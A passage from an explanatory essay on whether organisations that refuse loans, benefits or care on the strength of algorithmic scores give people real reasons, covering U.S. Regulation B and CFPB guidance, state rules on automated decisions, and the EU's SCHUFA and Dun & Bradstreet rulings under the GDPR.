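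Even an officer who defers entirely to the score may have a reason that is about the customer. He might say that he refused her because he believed she was likely to default, and that the score was merely his evidence. But that reason is the bank's conclusion about her. She has probably guessed it already, but she can't guess which facts led to it.

People can occasionally act on a bare result. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, saw the possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles it. The colour was a useful clue only to someone who already knew what an employer may test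 for, and Vredenburgh's point is that most people in Behm's position do not have such a father.

The score may also be the legal criterion. Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that an official can easily show how she did her duty if a statute expressly requires her to use the tool. The Arkansas nurses were close to this position, since the programme's rules tied weekly hours to tiers. Naming a person's tier was therefore enough to show that the state had followed its rules, but it would not have explained to Bradley Ledgerwood why he was in that tier.

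Laboratory tests are the strongest example in favour of relying on an instrument. A surgeon may postpone an operation because a test shows that the patient's blood clots too slowly. She may have no idea how the analyser works, but nobody thinks she lacks a reason. A bank could argue that it also has a reason when it denies a loan based on a model that has predicted defaults accurately for years.

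Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss this defence using a distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A first-order reason counts directly for or against a decision, as a record of repeated offences counts against releasing someone on bail. A second-order reason concerns whether to act on first-order reasons at all. The need to decide quickly is one, and a model's good track record is another. The legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule argue that agencies are often right to act on second-order reasons, mainly where the facts don't favour any option over the others. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that in such a case the agency isn't hiding anything, because it has no first-order reasons left to give. But such reasons do exist when a model marks someone as a high risk. Something about the customer raised her estimated risk from 5 per cent to 12, and the bank acts on it without telling her what it was. Sarid and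 Ben-Zvi accept that speed and accuracy may make this worthwhile, but they count it as a real loss to the person.

The surgeon's case differs from the bank's in ways that support them. Her test result shows that the patient's blood clots slowly, and she can explain why that makes surgery dangerous. If the patient doubts the result, the laboratory can test a new sample. A default score doesn't identify any such condition, and rerunning the model on the same mistyped rent gives the same score. The score is also a forecast about a group, so even if the model is perfectly accurate, 88 out of every 100 customers given a 12 per cent risk of default would have repaid. Validation shows how well the model performs across all the bank's customers, which is a good reason to buy it, but it can't show whether the bank had this customer's rent right.

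### Can a bank know what its employee doesn't?

The bank owes the customer reasons, and it may know things that the officer does not. Sarid and Ben-Zvi observe that complex bodies with long chains of decisions can have motivating reasons too. Vredenburgh makes the related point that hierarchies divide up work, which scatters knowledge of the rules and the facts among many people. In this respect, the loan officer is no worse off than a clerk who sends out a committee's decision.

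So the reasons behind a score can sometimes be found. If a developer at the bank can establish that missed payments added 7 points, and she tells the officer before he writes the letter, he can give the second customer a true and useful reason without understanding the model himself. US credit law works on this assumption when it requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal.

The knowledge must still exist somewhere, and somebody must be able to collect it. Arkansas had lost the data behind its table of hours. Washington, D.C., used a complex proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and Vredenburgh reports that teachers could not find anyone who could explain why they had lost their jobs. Pointing to "the organisation" in such a case does not supply the missing reasons.

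Some scholars think an agency could satisfy the duty by describing how the model was designed, including its training data and the technique its developers used. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official explaining how she got her post. Information about design can expose biased data or sloppy testing, and a court may need it for that purpose. It may even show why a particular customer failed if the model is a simple scorecard. But when a model derives its own rules from the data, nobody can tell from the design how it reached an individual result, so the customer still doesn't know what counted against her.

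### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics hold models to a standard that people have never met. They quote a researcher on lending who says that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one. A loan officer who acts on such an impression will probably write "insufficient income" as the reason for a denial and may sincerely believe it. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

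Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they oppose requiring it to expose a model's internal workings. If someone asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, the useful answer is that she is saving to buy a house, and a list of her brain states would not help. They think explanations of a model should be given at the same practical level. They mainly criticise a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which was willing to delay the use of deep neural networks for some purposes until someone could explain their decisions thoroughly. They say this could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that stand to gain most from them.

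The double standard may have a psychological source. In work described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly think they understand how other humans decide.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi agree that nobody needs an account of an official's brain processes, which cause decisions without justifying them, but they deny that this makes people as opaque as models. They argue that officials can usually say which considerations moved them, and that although officials are sometimes wrong or dishonest, lawyers are practised at questioning their answers. This seems right for a reasoned ruling on a benefits claim, but less convincing for a quick judgement about a stranger's reliability, where the evidence that people rationalise is most troubling.

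Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that models are as transparent as people, but argues that human opacity is safer. It is stable and much the same in everyone, whereas models change quickly, differ from one another, and may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. The claim that human opacity is much the same in everyone is doubtful in lending, because a bank with 500 loan officers has 500 sets of hunches, while a single model would at least treat all its customers alike. But Hill has a point that a model's discrimination may be harder to anticipate. A complaints investigator would know to ask whether an officer disliked the customer's accent, but not whether an odd combination of twelve variables affected the decision.

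People also commit themselves when they give reasons. If an officer refuses one customer because she has been in her job for only six months, and the next day approves another who has been in his for three months, a colleague can accuse the officer of inconsistency, and the officer may change his practice. When a separate program generates a reason for a model's output, that reason does not constrain the model's later outputs.

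An officer who defers to a model's score knows exactly why he refused the customer, but he has little to report beyond the score. He would be in the same position if a colleague had left him a note that read "refuse her" and gone home. Most people would think the note an inadequate basis for a letter explaining the refusal, so the argument that a score alone is inadequate holds human and machine advice to the same standard.

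Similarly, public bodies in much of Europe are already expected under administrative law to connect the facts of a case to the law and the outcome, whoever or whatever produced the draft, so one could argue that they need no new rule for models. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU bodies, calls the existing duty a useful starting point but finds that it leaves several things unclear when officials rely on AI. Even a letter that connects the facts to the law impeccably can be a rationalisation.

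### Thinking as a duty

Nevada has planned to use a generative AI system to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The system would take the hearing transcript and documents, recommend a result and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that a referee who signs such a draft has not done her job, even if its reasons are good, because she cannot delegate her duty to think about the case.

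His best support is an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. A minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, and relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". His staff could help him find out what the representations contained, but he could not simply adopt the staff's assessment of what they were worth. A referee who accepts a program's analysis of the evidence seems to adopt the program's assessment of what that evidence is worth.

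The case is limited as a general rule because it depended on a statute that required the minister himself to consider the material, and no such statute applies to a loan officer. Pasquale notes that American law emphasizes explanation rather than consideration. He also argues that a program lacks the felt experience that helps a judge understand what a refusal will do to someone. This argument depends on a contestable view of what good judgement requires, but the legal argument does not rely on that view.

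Even where the duty exists, it is hard to enforce. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but saw that somebody would have to define rubber-stamping, detect it and pay for the checks. Samaha also thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a reasonable way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. Pasquale himself would not ask for much thought about a red-light camera ticket or an online fishing licence application, provided that people can appeal to a human. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

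Pasquale's argument matters most for a bank or agency that manages to obtain the true reasons for its model's score. It can then send an accurate letter even though nobody there has considered whether those reasons are good. A car loan applicant may not mind, but a claimant who has presented her case to a referee at a benefits hearing can reasonably expect the referee to have thought about it.

### Three honest options

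An organisation that wants to refuse someone without sending an empty letter or a rationalisation has three options. In the first, someone with access to the model works out what counted against the customer, and the officer passes on those reasons. This is the cheapest option for a lender with many applications, and it lets the officer defer to the model. However, it is honest only if the reasons describe what the model computed, and it does not satisfy a law that requires an official to consider the case personally.

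The loan officer can form his own reasons instead of deferring to the score. He reads the file and is prepared to approve the loan even though the model recommends refusal. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 recommended refusals would take him about 167 hours. He can still use the score as evidence, but if it made the difference between approval and refusal, he has to say so.

If neither is possible, the organisation can choose not to refuse anyone because of the score. It might use a green light to approve loans quickly and a red one as a prompt to investigate, then refuse only on grounds that somebody can state. Vredenburgh would sometimes insist on this. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules.

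This last option costs money. The bank would lose an average of 20 on every loan to a customer with a 12 per cent risk of default, using the earlier figures (100 earned on a good loan, 900 lost on a bad one). A state that stopped cutting care on the basis of an unexplained score would pay for some hours that a correct assessment would have withheld. If the state keeps making these cuts, a disabled man may have nobody to help him wash and eat, and no way to show that the score was wrong.

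## What must a lender tell a refused applicant in the United States?

An American bank that refuses a customer because of a score must tell her more than the score. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and later extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B sets out how they must do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Parts of the commentary cover lenders that combine a score with a person's judgement, so it is fairly clear what a lender must tell the applicant when a loan officer defers to the score.

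### Who gets a notice, and when

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the text of the rule, sets the same limit when a lender takes "adverse action" on an existing account, such as closing it. Refusing to refinance a loan also counts as adverse action if the borrower applied properly, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*.

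The notice must normally be in writing, but the lender can either give its reasons or tell the customer that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The Act itself gives lenders this choice, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it revised the sample letters that lenders can copy. A lender can therefore comply with the law even if a customer who doesn't ask never learns why she was refused.

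A lender must give reasons to a business with revenue above $1 million only if the business asks for them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all its notices orally, including the reasons.

The duty can also arise before anyone fills in a form. Suppose a customer asks a bank officer how much she could borrow, and he looks at her record and says he wouldn't approve a mortgage because she has been bankrupt. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, he has denied an application for credit, and the bank must give her a notice.

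A lender may refuse an application as incomplete if it can't decide without the missing information. But if it had enough information to decide and turned the applicant down, it must give the actual reasons. The Indiana welfare notices that cited "failure to cooperate" would have been easier to challenge under a rule like this one.

### Why "your score was too low" is insufficient

Regulation B requires the lender's statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

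The commentary sets no number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and the commentary allows "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The earlier customer's debts added 6 points to her risk and her new job added 1. The lender could list "existing debts" and "length of employment" in her letter without telling her that the debts mattered six times as much or that paying off half of them would be enough.

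The bank also does not have to disclose its limit, so the applicant will not learn from the letter that a competitor with a higher limit might lend to her.

The rule also does little to help catch errors. If an officer mistypes an applicant's rent, the bank can comply by giving "housing costs" as a reason. That reason is accurate, because the model did score her housing costs, but the rule doesn't require the bank to disclose the figure it used, so she has to suspect a mistake and ask.

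### Score, judgement or both

The commentary ties the reasons to the way in which the lender reached its decision.

| How the lender came to refuse | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed on the score | Factors that the model scored |
| A person judged the file without a score | Factors in the record that this person actually reviewed |
| The applicant passed on the score, then a person refused her | Factors that the person reviewed, even if the model had scored them too |
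| The score fell into a middle "gray band", then a person refused her | Both the score and the person's review |
| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal | That fact |

These categories fit the traffic light used in many banks quite well. A red light is a failed score, so the model's factors supply the reasons. If the light is green but the officer refuses the customer anyway, he must give the reasons he found in her file. A yellow light is the gray band, and an analyst who then refuses her has to report what counted against her in both the model and the file. (The lender may choose among several methods of picking out the model's main factors, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just passed.)

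Suppose the bank's manual says that officers make the decisions and the model only advises them. An officer sees a red light, signs the refusal without reading the file, and then needs a reason to put in the letter. The top sheet in the file is a pay slip showing a modest income, so he writes "insufficient income". If income was not among the model's main factors, the letter is wrong, even if a careful officer could have refused the customer for her income. She was refused because of her score, whatever the manual says about who decides, so the letter must give the main factors behind that score.

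Regulation B thus comes close to requiring the operative reason. A lender can't substitute a justification found afterwards, even a sound one, and when a person makes the decision, the stated reasons must relate to what that person "actually reviewed". That phrase is slightly too loose, since a loan officer can review an applicant's pay slip but refuse the loan because of the applicant's accent. But the notice must also state the principal reasons for the refusal, so merely listing what the officer reviewed would not be enough.

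The gray band is harder, because an analyst who gets a yellow case may glance at the file, find nothing for or against the applicant, and refuse because the model's estimate was on the high side. The commentary calls for reasons from both components, but her review produced none. That requirement seems to rest on the assumption that a person who assesses a file will find something in it. The accurate letter would list only the model's factors. A bank that reads the commentary mechanically might instead give its analysts a box for their reasons, and they would enter some even when their review had produced none.

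Similarly, the officer who averaged his own low estimate of a customer's risk with the model's high one refused her because of the factors behind the model's estimate, so she needs to hear about those factors.

Regulation B allows a loan officer to defer to a model. It does not require the officer to read the file or be able to disagree with the model, and a bank can refuse applicants automatically, with no officer involved. The regulation therefore does not assure applicants that a person considered their case. The bank must, however, find out which factors counted against the applicant in the model and report those, rather than reasons an officer thought of while writing the letter.

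If the bank had stored the model's main factors with each decision, an examiner could check whether the reasons in a letter came from the model or from the pay slip.

### When nobody can say what the model counted

A bank that bought a complicated model from a vendor may have nobody who can identify which factors led to a denial. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a guidance document for the agencies that enforce consumer credit law, the CFPB concluded that a lender must still give specific reasons even if its algorithm prevents it from identifying them. Financial Services Perspectives, a legal blog, quotes a passage in which the bureau said that a lender's lack of understanding of its own methods is "not a cognizable defense".

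On this view, a bank should not use the model to refuse people if it can't give specific reasons, whether secrecy, complexity or a lack of training keeps it from knowing them.

Regulation B comes with sample letters that contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. A lender with an unusual model may find that none of them fits and tick the nearest. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of her profession. The lender might treat profession as a sign of future earnings and tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The CFPB said that this would likely not satisfy the lender's duty to give reasons. The lender should instead alter the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

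It took the same position on customers who already have credit. If a lender cuts someone's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. There is a good argument for being this strict. Lenders do not have to explain why a factor matters, so the customer learns only its name, and a euphemism would hide even that. For example, an applicant who was refused because of her profession but told "insufficient income" may go looking for overtime. If she is told "profession", she knows that overtime won't help but another lender might.

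The circulars gave much less guidance on how a lender should find the principal reasons in a model whose inputs interact in complicated ways. This difficulty came from the lender's own choice to use such a model, though the lender could fairly complain that it had a firm duty and little help in meeting it.

### What the withdrawals changed

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

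According to the notice, many past documents misinterpreted the law. Its two examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages. It doesn't describe either circular on credit refusals as mistaken.

The duty to give reasons survived because the circulars had not created it. The CFPB had said in 2023 that such documents impose no legal requirements on lenders. The regulation bans citing a failed score, and its commentary requires lenders to name the factors actually scored. Neither contains an exception for complex models. The point about checklists also came from the regulation, whose notes on the sample forms say that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason listed.

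When the CFPB withdrew the guidance, lenders lost its worked examples and had less reason to fear the bureau. The CFPB said it did not intend to prioritise enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance while its review continues. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, and a refused applicant can sue under the Act. A court would have to decide for itself whether a lender can give "insufficient income" as the reason when the actual reason was the applicant's profession, but it would be interpreting the same text as the bureau did.

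*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade magazine article from July 2026, claims that the bureau has reversed its position. It reports that a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 holds lenders that use machine-learning models fully responsible for giving specific reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to the mortgage industry, and no official publication has confirmed the circular. His description matches Circular 2022-03 so closely that he may have confused the two. If the new circular exists, it restates a duty that lenders already have.

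The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the notice requirements. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists them among the parts that the new rule does not change. The corrected text of the proposal, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), also contains no amendment to section 1002.9. The changes concern discrimination. Under the amended regulation, in effect since 21 July 2026, the Act does not forbid a neutral practice merely because it harms one group more than others. Plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit have asked a federal court to strike down the rule.

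This still affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. The notices were meant to help expose discrimination as well as let people repair their credit. Suppose a letter lists "profession" as a reason, and the lender's treatment of that profession mostly excludes women. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to show that the lender intended to disadvantage women, unless she can persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading or find a state law that helps her.

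The CFPB also removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, in a rule of May 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. A refused business can still get its own reasons, but outsiders lose one way to check whether a lender gives every applicant the same four reasons.

### A second list of reasons

A refusal letter often contains another set of factors that are easy to mistake for the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a lender relies on information from a credit bureau. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. The limit is five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the customer.

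The key factors explain the credit score, while the principal reasons explain the refusal. Suppose a bank's model takes the credit bureau's score as one input, together with income, rent and time in the job. A customer's score is 690, slightly lowered by a large credit card balance. That score is good enough for the bank, but the model counts her rent heavily against her and the bank refuses her. Her letter must give the 690 and the card balance under one Act, and her rent under the other. If the bank gave only the first list, she might pay off the card, apply again and be refused again because of the rent. The CFPB's commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. If a bank refuses an applicant because a credit report shows unpaid debts, the letter must mention the debts, not just say that the bank consulted a report.

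Unlike Regulation B, the second Act gives the applicant a look at the data. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, the lender must use the notice to tell the customer which credit bureau supplied the report, that she can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The lender must also tell her that the credit bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain the lender's reasons. She can therefore discover a loan that she never took out, but not that an officer mistyped her rent, because that error is in the bank's own file.

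This Act also requires employers, landlords and insurers to give notice when they turn someone down because of a consumer report. Neither Act would have helped Bradley Ledgerwood in Arkansas, because his care hours were not credit and the state had set them with its own assessment.

### Colorado and California

Two states have added rules on automated decisions in general. Colorado's SB 26-189 imposes duties from 1 January 2027, but its implementing rules are still in draft and a court order limits enforcement. A lender there therefore can't yet be sure what it will have to say about a refusal that a person signs.

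California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use it for significant decisions, including whether to grant a loan. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how it produced the outcome. In many cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a human.

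All of this applies only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A signature doesn't settle that. For a person to count as involved, she must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer who signs every red light without opening the file fails this test, so his refusals count as automated. An analyst who reads the file and could approve the loan passes it. (European courts have had to draw a similar line for credit scores.)

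In California, the right to an explanation depends on whether the person who signed gave the decision any thought, which Regulation B does not consider. The analyst's customer has no right to one under these rules, even if the score was the deciding factor against her, whereas Regulation B would require the lender to give both customers reasons. The California rules also give banks an obvious motive to describe their officers as analysts.

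The California rules will do little for most people who apply for a car loan. The privacy statute behind them exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, and largely exempts credit reports. Together, these exemptions cover nearly everything in an ordinary consumer's loan file. A sole trader who applies for a business loan may have stronger rights, because the federal law protects only people who borrow for personal or household purposes. She would then have a right to learn the logic of the model used to refuse her a loan for a van, while a consumer refused a loan for a family car by the same bank would get only a brief reason such as "length of employment".

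## When do European and British data laws require an explanation?

Since 2018, the EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to banks, insurers, benefits offices and other organisations that use such data. Under the GDPR, a customer whose bank refuses her a car loan can ask for the data that the bank's model used and for an explanation of how the model reached its result. For years, however, she seemed to lose the right to that explanation once a bank employee signed the refusal.

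### A signature as a way out

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on her consent, it must also let her bring in a human, put her point of view and contest the result. (A law that authorises such decisions has to contain safeguards of its own.)

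Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes and, "at least in those cases", get "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information about automated decisions without being asked.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase comes from recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights by themselves. *The Right to Explanation* therefore says it is contested whether the GDPR contains a true right to explanation.

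The word "solely" in Article 22 was another difficulty, one that had long worried lawyers, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. If an officer clicks "confirm" under every red light, the bank can say that a person made each decision, and then Article 22 seems not to apply. European regulators rejected the crudest version of this argument in guidelines adopted in 2018, which said that an organisation could not fabricate human involvement and that a reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. But a customer who is refused has no way to show what the officer did before signing the letter.

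Companies could also divide the work. If a credit bureau calculated the score and a bank acted on it, the bureau could say that it had not made the decision, and the bank could say that its employee had.

### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, used this defence. It estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions.

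The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA produced that result by automated means. The CJEU held that the score had a significant effect because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

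A credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The Court wanted to close a gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because a bank generally doesn't have the information needed to do so.

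The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The only candidate was a provision of German law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

The judgment makes it legally important how closely a bank follows a score. Suppose two banks buy the same score. At one, officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who fall below the bureau's recommended level. At the other, analysts read the files and refuse 60. A given applicant's score would be an automated decision when the bureau sends it to the first bank, but probably not when it sends it to the second. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment this way, saying it made no difference whether people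 at the banks took part in the decisions, because they followed the scores almost every time.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". A refusal rate is a poor measure of it because decisions can match a score that barely influences them, as they did with the admissions officers whom Lee and colleagues studied. A court would learn more from cases in which the score and the file supported different decisions.

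SCHUFA less clearly protects a customer whose bank runs its own model. The Court was worried about a gap in protection that arises when a third company calculates the score, whereas a bank with its own model can find out what the model computed, even if it chooses not to. On a broad reading, the model's red light is still a decision if the officer draws strongly on it. On a narrower reading, a court would have to ask whether the officer's own part was meaningful. If an officer signs every red light without opening the file, the decision counts as automated on both readings. The readings give different results for the earlier officer who averaged his own estimate of a customer's risk with the model's, because he thought about her case but the score determined the outcome.

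### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The SCHUFA case established who must explain a score that comes from an outside company. A later case about an Austrian phone contract settled much of what the explanation must contain.

A mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The company had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

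CK still got no further information, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company ought to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information.

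There was reason to want a check, because the information the company had sent CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, while the phone operator had received the opposite assessment.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The Court derived this right from the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to exercise without knowing the reasons for the decision. It added that a company still has this duty when its model is complex.

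The phrase "actually applied" brings the GDPR close to requiring the operative reason. An account of equal weighting would not be enough if the phone operator had acted on a different calculation. The CJEU said the company would have to explain any difference between the two results.

The Court also held that sending someone a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, does not amount to an explanation. The earlier customer whose rent the officer mistyped as 1,900 instead of 900 shows why. With everything else about her folded into the first number, a bank's model might calculate her chance of default, *p*, as

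ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.85 + 0.00045 × rent.

The formula gives 12 per cent at a rent of 1,900 and 8 per cent at 900. It fully describes how rent affected her result, but few customers could use it.

The CJEU suggested that a court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the outcome. The bank's limit is 10 per cent, which the formula reaches at a rent of about 1,450, so the bank could write, "We would have approved the loan if your rent had been below 1,450." The customer pays 900 and would see at once that something was wrong. She could also ask for the rent figure the bank used, since the GDPR separately entitles her to her data. An American lender could have given "housing costs" as the reason without telling her more.

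A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because the authority or court must weigh those interests in each case.

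### Is it a hollow victory?

Some legal commentators regard the ruling as a Pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest automated decisions, and the judgment offers some support for that view. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check that the company's explanation was true. The Court replied only that she was entitled to check her personal data, and it did not require the company to hand over everything on the expert's list. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company's account of her good credit clashed with the refusal. She would have had no reason to doubt an equally false account that fitted the refusal.

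The handling of trade secrets has a similar weakness. An official or judge may see the formula while the person it concerns does not, so that person depends on the official or judge to understand it. More than five years also passed between CK's win in 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year.

Still, "Pyrrhic" seems too strong for the customer with the mistyped rent, who needs a short, accurate statement far more than a formula. The criticism is fairer for someone who suspects that the statement is untrue, or that the model discriminates in a way no single case would reveal. That person needs an authority willing to inspect the model, and the ruling at least requires companies to disclose their secrets to one.

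### The Dutch regulator's draft

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 that tries to turn the two judgments into practical instructions. It took comments until 26 May. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the AP distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. The general explanation covers the kinds of data the system may use and how much they usually count. Organisations should publish it before they decide anything, for example on the application form.

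Someone who is refused can then ask for the specific explanation, which must cover the data used as factors in her case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. A customer would learn how much more her debts counted than her new job. Regulation B allows an American lender to leave out this comparison. The regulator suggests giving a short overview first and letting people click through to the detail.

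PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), an article in a marketing trade publication, describes some of the draft's examples. In Finland, a man asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The regulator also gives an example of a bad explanation, in which a bank tells someone that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". It would prefer the bank to say that the size of the loan he wanted was the most important factor.

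The draft's requirements are strictest for opaque models. In a simple model, the effect of each input is easy to state. The regulator's example is a model that prices a house in Groningen at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for every square metre. In an opaque model, many inputs interact, and raising one of them may push the result up for one person and down for another. PPC Land reports that the regulator does not think any technique yet explains such models well enough for an automated decision. The regulator also would not accept a language model's own explanation of its answer. Before deploying a model, an organisation has to work out whether it will be able to explain the results.

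The CFPB took much the same line in the circular it withdrew in 2025. In Europe, however, a bank with an opaque model has another option. It can put an employee between the model and the customer and say that the decision is no longer automated. Strict rules for automated decisions thus give it a motive to create the kind of reviewer who signs without reasons of his own, unless regulators and courts look at what he does. (The AP has separate guidelines on organising human intervention, which the Dutch government described in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).)

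The regulator does not appear to have finalised its draft explanation guidance by early November 2026, although it promised to publish it "later this year" in the programme for a May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Even a good final text will help only people who ask. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April, nearly two in five did not know they could request human intervention in an automated decision.

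### The fine on Uber

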